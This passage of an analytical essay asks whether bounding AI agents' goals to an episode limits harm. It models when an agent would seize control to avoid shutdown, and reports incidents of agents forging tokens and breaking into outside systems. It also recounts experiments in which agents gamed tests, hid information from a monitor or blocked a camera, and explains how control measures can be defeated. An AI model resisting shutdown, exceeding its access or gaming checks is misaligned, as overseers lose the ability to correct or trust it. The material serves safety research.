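Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, provides a way to estimate the effect. In this model, an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and at every step people shut it down with probability p. It can instead spend one step seizing control, at a cost C, after which nobody can ever shut it down. An agent with discount rate γ does so if C is less than

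γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to seize control and be safe from shutdown. With γ at 0.5, it wouldn't seize control even if it could do so without giving up any reward and faced a 50% chance of shutdown at each step. Saklakov concludes that short-sighted agents are less worrying, though perhaps also less useful.

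The model uses discounting and has no fixed end. Replacing the discount with a cutoff after N steps, and counting every reward before it in full, gives a limit of

(N − 1) − [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p

Saklakov also assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt ends the agent's rewards, and C is zero, the agent needs a chance of success of at least [1 − (1 − p)^N]/[p(N − 1)]. With p at 1%, the results are:

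| Steps in the episode | Most the agent would pay for certain control | Lowest chance of success worth a free attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | No chance is high enough |
| 100 | 35.6 steps of reward | 64% |
| 1,000 | 899 steps of reward | 10% |

In a 10-step episode, the agent loses more by spending a step on the attempt than it expects to lose through shutdown. The attempt first becomes worthwhile at 15 steps, but only slightly. By 1,000 steps, the agent is almost certain to be shut down before the end, so even a 10% chance of success is worth taking. In this model, a bounded goal can therefore make an agent completely safe or hardly safer at all, depending on N.

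Real developers don't shut agents down at random. If an agent that behaves well can expect to finish its job, its p is close to zero and it has almost no reason to seize control. A company that gives agents long jobs and often cancels them halfway gives its agents more reason to seize control than a company that lets them finish.

Speed has a similar effect to length. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in an hour-long episode and would have to give up 50 steps' worth of reward to seize control. It won't, since the most it would give up is 35.6 steps' worth. A model ten times as fast takes 1,000 steps in the same hour, and its chance of shutdown per step falls to 0.1% because people react no faster than before. It would give up to about 367 steps' worth, so it would seize control.

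Developers have several reasons to lengthen episodes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts demand for long-horizon agents because people want to automate long projects, such as running a company. Short-horizon systems can do parts of such a project and write long-term plans for people to carry out, but competition may push companies to automate the whole project.

Companies may also keep training agents on their everyday work. Redwood Research warns that if each action's reward depends on an estimate of how much it helps the company's AI system as a whole, an agent might treat its entire deployment as one episode. It would then have a reason to cooperate with every other copy and would lose the selfishness that made it easier to control.

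Longer episodes may also make beyond-episode goals more likely. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on month-long tasks gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, so it would need less change to start planning for next year. He admits that he can't fully justify this. He also notes that a month is far shorter than a trillion years, and that the usual training pressure against beyond-episode goals still applies.

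### When each side is right

A bounded goal limits harm most when the main danger is that the agent itself will act again after the episode ends. A coding agent that spends twenty minutes in an isolated container, on a problem it can solve, has little time to do damage and leaves behind little that anyone else can access. If its reward is also final when the scorer finishes, it has nothing to gain from hiding what it did. Knowing that such an agent's goal is bounded removes most of a developer's remaining concerns.

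The sceptics are right about an agent that has a week to work, access to all of a company's systems and a task it may be unable to finish. It can do great harm before the goal's time limit, T, it may see a gamble as its best option, and other agents or thieves can use what it leaves behind. OpenAI's July tests were much closer to this case. Bounding the goals in those tests would still have been worthwhile, but fixing the impossible tasks and the shared server would probably have prevented more harm.

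The two-agent example gives a rough way to choose between such measures when the agent may have later aims. If q is 50%, halving it reduces the unbounded agent's expected harm by $225,000, while bounding the agent's goal reduces that harm by $50,000. If q is 1%, halving it reduces the harm by $4,500, and bounding the goal reduces it by $99,000.

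## Ways to make the effects end with the episode

An agent with an episode-bounded goal can still leave behind accounts, programs and settings, so a developer who wants these gone when the episode ends has to arrange that separately. The developer can limit what the agent can affect, penalize it for lasting changes, have an overseer who considers longer-term effects approve its steps, or train and instruct it to stay within its task and clean up after itself.

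### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes isolating the agent from the outside world during each episode, as well as limiting its goal to that episode. The design, called Boxed Myopic AI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the only door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of zero for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator returns to start the next episode.

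Power in the outside world is therefore useless to the agent, but the agent still has to learn this. An agent that learns from experience how the world works might conclude that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does. The agent might then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the cell.

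The design therefore favours theories that need little memory. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells make a theory about a thousand times less likely at the start. A theory in which outside events affect the reward should need extra memory, because it has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. According to the main theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the agent eventually settles, for good, on theories in which its actions can't affect the episode's reward through the outside world.

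The theorem assumes that the harmful theories need more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues note that programs with above-median scores on a public reinforcement-learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. The theorem also assumes that the agent's list of theories includes the exact truth about the world, so the agent would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. No computer could do this, and the 2021 version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, still describes the algorithm as far from practical. The guarantee applies only in the long run, although the researchers expect the agent to learn early that no reward comes after the door opens.

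The room removes the agent's reason to change the outside world, but the operator still leaves with its answer. The agent benefits from any answer that convinces the operator, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues also consider an agent that threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. It would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens outside. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, since the operator can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room. That doesn't help if the operator believes a bad plan is good and carries it out.

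A network connection violates the design's central condition. For example, the server that the payment agent rented could speed up the agent's tests before its reward was final.

Some tasks can be graded before their results affect the real world. A coding agent, for example, can write a fix inside a container, and the company can deploy it only after the grade is final. This doesn't work for an agent that has to book a flight or rent a server, because it can't finish without a response from outside the container.

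### Expiry, disposal and rebuilding

When an agent does need outside access, the company can make that access expire automatically. An indifferent agent then leaves nothing usable behind, even if it never cleans up. In the earlier example, agents created 20 leftovers a day that lasted 30 days on average, so 600 were in place at any time. If all 20 were credentials that expired after an hour, usually no more than one would be active at a time.

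Expiry dates work only if the agent can't choose them. OpenAI's July agents obtained year-long tokens and later forged their own. The agent therefore must not have access to the system that sets the limit, and a credential shouldn't be able to create another that expires later than it does. Renewal should require somebody other than the agent or a program it started. The same rule can apply to rented computers. If the payment agent's server had been set to shut down unless an employee renewed it, and its token had expired an hour after the job, neither would have been usable the next morning.

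Access that expires too early can make things worse. If the data agent's access might run out in minute 40, the agent has a reason to create its own permanent account. In that example, the agent avoided asking for access because requests to a person succeeded only 90% of the time. If requests to an automatic service for temporary access succeeded more than 97% of the time, asking would become the agent's best plan.

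Disposable environments remove whatever an agent leaves inside them, because the company starts each run from a clean copy and deletes that copy afterwards. Any service that several runs share also needs to be reset between runs, or copied separately for each run. Otherwise, what one run leaves there will still be present in the next.

A company can rebuild machines on a schedule if they have to outlast an episode. With 20 new leftovers a day and a rebuild every week, the number of leftovers rises from zero to at most 140 between rebuilds and averages about 70. The company has to rebuild connected machines together, because a program that copies itself can return from any machine that hasn't been rebuilt yet. It also has to replace keys and passwords, because a stolen password will still work on a rebuilt machine if the company copies the old list of users onto it.

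A rebuild doesn't remove undiscovered flaws or the agents' reason for breaking in. OpenAI brought its new copy of Artifactory online at 01:16 on 6 July. Early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI has since announced much broader changes to its research systems. It now requires untrusted code from models to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. High-risk jobs are barred from even indirect internet access, except for a restricted service that supplies stored copies of web pages for particular tasks. The company is isolating or replacing the services that these jobs share, and is developing tools to stop a whole class of tests at once.

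OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

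These measures should prevent many escapes and shorten others. But the published plan doesn't set a maximum lifetime for credentials or call for a list of what each run has left behind. If an agent creates an account with permission and then forgets to close it, the account wouldn't cross any boundary, so it might not trigger an alert.

### Charging for lasting changes

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. This change is hard to measure. Counting every altered file would give a harmless log entry the same weight as the loss of a patient's records, so researchers have mostly tried to measure what a change makes possible or impossible.

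Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It measures how much harder it has become to get to other states of the world:

penalty(s) = average over all states g of max(R(s′, g) − R(s, g), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(s, g) is γ to the power of the number of steps needed to get from s to g, or zero if g can't be reached. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, every state that includes the database becomes unreachable, and the penalty is large. If the agent leaves an administrator account that anyone in charge could delete with one command, the earlier states are only one step further away, and with γ at 0.99, R falls by 1%. Relative reachability therefore penalizes irreversible changes heavily, but hardly penalizes a durable change that somebody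 could easily reverse but nobody does.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced and Turner's thesis develops, comes closer to charging for the account. It compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals after taking an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = average over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

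Q_i(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Administrator rights would make many goals easier to achieve, so creating the account would incur a large penalty.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a *future-tasks penalty*, which in practice is a bonus that the agent forfeits if it leaves the world in a poor state for later work. In its simplest form, for a world without chance events, the agent receives this when its task ends:

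bonus(s) = β × sum over tasks i of F(i) × γ^max(n_i(s), n_i(s′))

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and n_i is the number of steps that task would take. Using the larger of the two step counts keeps the agent from earning extra by making a task easier than it would have been without the agent. If every task is to reach some state and all tasks are equally likely, the bonus ranks outcomes exactly as relative reachability does. The tasks can also be more realistic. Li and colleagues measured a loss of this kind when they tested how well new agents did starting from failed agents' end states.

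In gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, agents trained with these methods learned to avoid irreversible side effects such as pushing a box into a corner. Turner and colleagues then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a larger simulation based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects, though it modestly reduced the agent's performance on its task.

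In these simulations, a program can estimate what each action would make possible. But a company's network has no list of possible states, and nobody can easily work out what it would have looked like had the agent done nothing. For language-model agents, a cruder measure is more practical. A scorer could compare the system before and after the run, as Zhang and colleagues' scorers do, and deduct points for each new account, open port or scheduled job that the task didn't call for. *InfraBench* already includes cleanup checks for some leftovers, but it uses them to test agents, not to train them.

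### A nightly job and the penalty's horizon

Suppose an agent has until 3 pm to set up a job that will delete old files from a shared disk every night. A careful version of the job spares the folder of invoices and gives the agent a 0.96 chance of passing. A quicker version deletes everything more than a month old and gives the agent a 0.97 chance. The job will first run at 2 am, when the quicker version would delete 500 invoices that have no backup. The developers subtract 0.001 from the agent's reward for each lost invoice.

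| Losses counted until | Careful version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The next morning | 0.96 | 0.47 |

If the penalty counts only what has happened by 3 pm, the agent chooses the quick version, because all the invoices are still there. Deducting the 0.5 at 2 am would be too late to affect that choice, since the agent's goal is episode-bounded. The developers have to predict the loss and deduct the penalty before the reward is final. Relative reachability may not solve this on its own, since at 3 pm somebody could still cancel the job and save the invoices. Some versions of these penalties handle delayed effects by simulating a period in which the agent does nothing and comparing the results. The simulation has to model the company's systems well enough to predict what will happen at 2 am.

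A penalty that does count future effects can also make the agent undo its own work. If the developers compare the final state with a world in which the agent never acted, the nightly job itself counts as a change. An agent that earns its reward when a scorer checks the job at 2:50, and is penalized for any changes still present at 3:00, has a reason to delete the job at 2:55. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back on the belt so that the world matches the one in which it did nothing.

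The usual remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing *at that moment*, as the formula for attainable utility preservation does. Once the job exists, doing nothing keeps it, so the agent gains nothing by removing it. Unfortunately, the same is true of the data agent's account. Let c be the charge for gaining the abilities that come with the account, and also for losing them. The two plans are then worth:

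leaving it: 0.97 − c

deleting it: 0.965 − 2c

The agent leaves the account in place whatever c is. If the developers compare the final state with the starting state instead, leaving the account is worth 0.97 − c and deleting it is worth 0.965, so the agent deletes it once c is above 0.005. But that comparison also penalizes the merged records unless the developers exempt them, so they have to specify which changes are the purpose of the task. This is hard for an open-ended job, but easier for accounts, tokens and firewall rules, because few tasks require a new one as part of the result.

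### An overseer who looks further ahead

Developers can also leave the agent short-sighted and let somebody else think about the future. *MONA*, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

This method trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't pass later rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them. The overseer has to judge each action before seeing how things turn out. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

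Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three experiments. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, regardless of how thorough they were. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

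In another, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

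The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using the applicant's nationality, and its performance stayed about the same when the researchers changed the nationality on the applications. The model with ordinary training scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor didn't notice it.

The third experiment used a gridworld in which an agent pushes a box into a hole for a reward. A camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA cheated in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

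None of these experiments measured what was left after an episode, but the method suits the problem well. The data agent normally gets no reward for deleting its account. An overseer who expects the account to cause harm worth 0.1 can give the agent a reward of 0.1 as soon as it deletes the account. Because the overseer accounts for the later harm, the agent doesn't need to care about what happens after the episode.

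The gridworld agent had an almost ideal overseer, since the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced this overseer with a classifier trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the short training may explain much of the drop.

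Approval also has to be independent of results. In the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries to influence the copy, and the cheating returned. An overseer who approved of the data agent's account because the merge later succeeded would also restore the original incentive.

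Not rewarding an agent for results can limit what it learns. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that confused top players but later proved brilliant. An agent that needs approval for each step would be unlikely to learn such a move. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time. They considered the possible harm still limited and recommended better monitoring first. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies, which strengthens the case for accepting some loss of capability.

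The method doesn't prevent harm done in a single step if the overseer mistakenly approves that step. For example, an agent that runs a 200-line script as one step could create an account on line 140, where the overseer might miss it. Smaller steps are easier to check, but an agent that runs 500 commands on each of 1,000 training jobs would need half a million ratings, and another model would have to provide most of them.

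The overseer is also open to persuasion. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The overseer can't judge the novel's effects without reading it, but reading it may persuade the overseer to approve of it. If overseers reject whatever they can't judge, the agent can only do things with obvious and immediate benefits.

### Training agents to tidy up

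A simpler option is to include cleanup in the reward. Under the data agent's ordinary reward, the advantage of leaving the account in place would take about 10,000 tries to show up. Suppose the scorer checks for new accounts before it records the reward and deducts 0.1 if it finds one. Leaving the account is then worth 0.87 and deleting it 0.965, and by the same two-standard-error rule the difference shows up after about 28 tries. If the scorer finds only half of the accounts, the difference shows up after about 130. Even a mediocre inspection could therefore teach an agent to clean up, as long as it happens before the reward is final.

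A model that seeks reward might not need the training. Redwood Research suggests that if developers have always described their rewards truthfully, such a model may change its behaviour as soon as it reads about a new reward in a prompt. The July agents acted on their beliefs about the scorer, even though those beliefs were wrong. Developers would have to give the rewards they described, because models that learn from their work over time would probably discover false descriptions and stop trusting them.

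Clean-up instructions also need to be specific, because vague requests to "clean up" have led agents to delete their users' source files. If an agent records each account, process and file when it creates it, the agent can work through the list at the end, and a separate program can check the result. This requires the agent to keep an honest list or the system to make one automatically.

OpenAI plans to expand several kinds of training, including material on the risks of destructive actions and unauthorised access, reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour, and training to make the model more honest about what it has done. It has also set thresholds for intervening when bad behaviour appears during training.

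### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The most striking result for instructions comes from a test OpenAI created after the July incident to measure how often a model doing ExploitGym tasks attacks infrastructure outside the scope of the task. In preliminary experiments, the rate "can drop" more than a hundredfold when the company replaces its usual research set-up, which has a short, generic system prompt, with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in products. OpenAI's report attributes the product set-up to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, the company's coding agent, in another.

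Even a much smaller reduction would matter, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the starting rate. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to be reasonably sure that the new rate was no higher than 0.1%. The wording "can drop" also suggests that the reduction may have been smaller in some comparisons.

The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. The comparison changed the prompt and the software together, so it doesn't show how much either contributed. Another company that copied only the prompt might get less benefit. The comparison also used the same kind of task as the incident, and the designers of the safeguards could study that incident. Instructions can also lose force during a run, as the reminder in Anthropic's PyPI replays did within three turns.

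A low rate is less reassuring when there are many agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. Most of the 700 were acting on messages from others, and fewer agents would post fewer messages. The number might therefore be lower than seven, although one agent was enough to start the July message board.

OpenAI also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent can carry them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record the company tested. This kind of review can stop an agent before it leaves anything behind. However, an agent that already has permission to create accounts wouldn't trigger the check by creating one or by forgetting to delete it. The hundredfold figure also leaves out what permitted work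 leaves behind, because it covers only attacks on infrastructure.

### What each approach reaches

The approaches differ in which leftovers they can end, and a company can combine them.

| Leftover | Most direct way to end or prevent it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An account or token | Expiry that the agent can't change | A stolen signing key, or a program that renews the token |
| A forgotten process or rented server | A disposable environment, or shutdown unless somebody renews it | A process on a machine that the company doesn't control |
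| A changed setting or disabled monitoring | Rebuilding from a trusted copy | A trusted copy that already contains the change |
| A scheduled job or a program that copies itself | Rebuilding every connected machine together | One machine that the company misses |
| Stolen data or copied weights | Blocking the transfer before it happens | Any route out that the company hasn't found |

Penalties, approval and training can in principle discourage all of these changes, but only if a scorer or overseer recognises the change in time. They are most useful against changes that expiry dates and rebuilds cannot reverse, such as copying a company's data to an outsider's disk.
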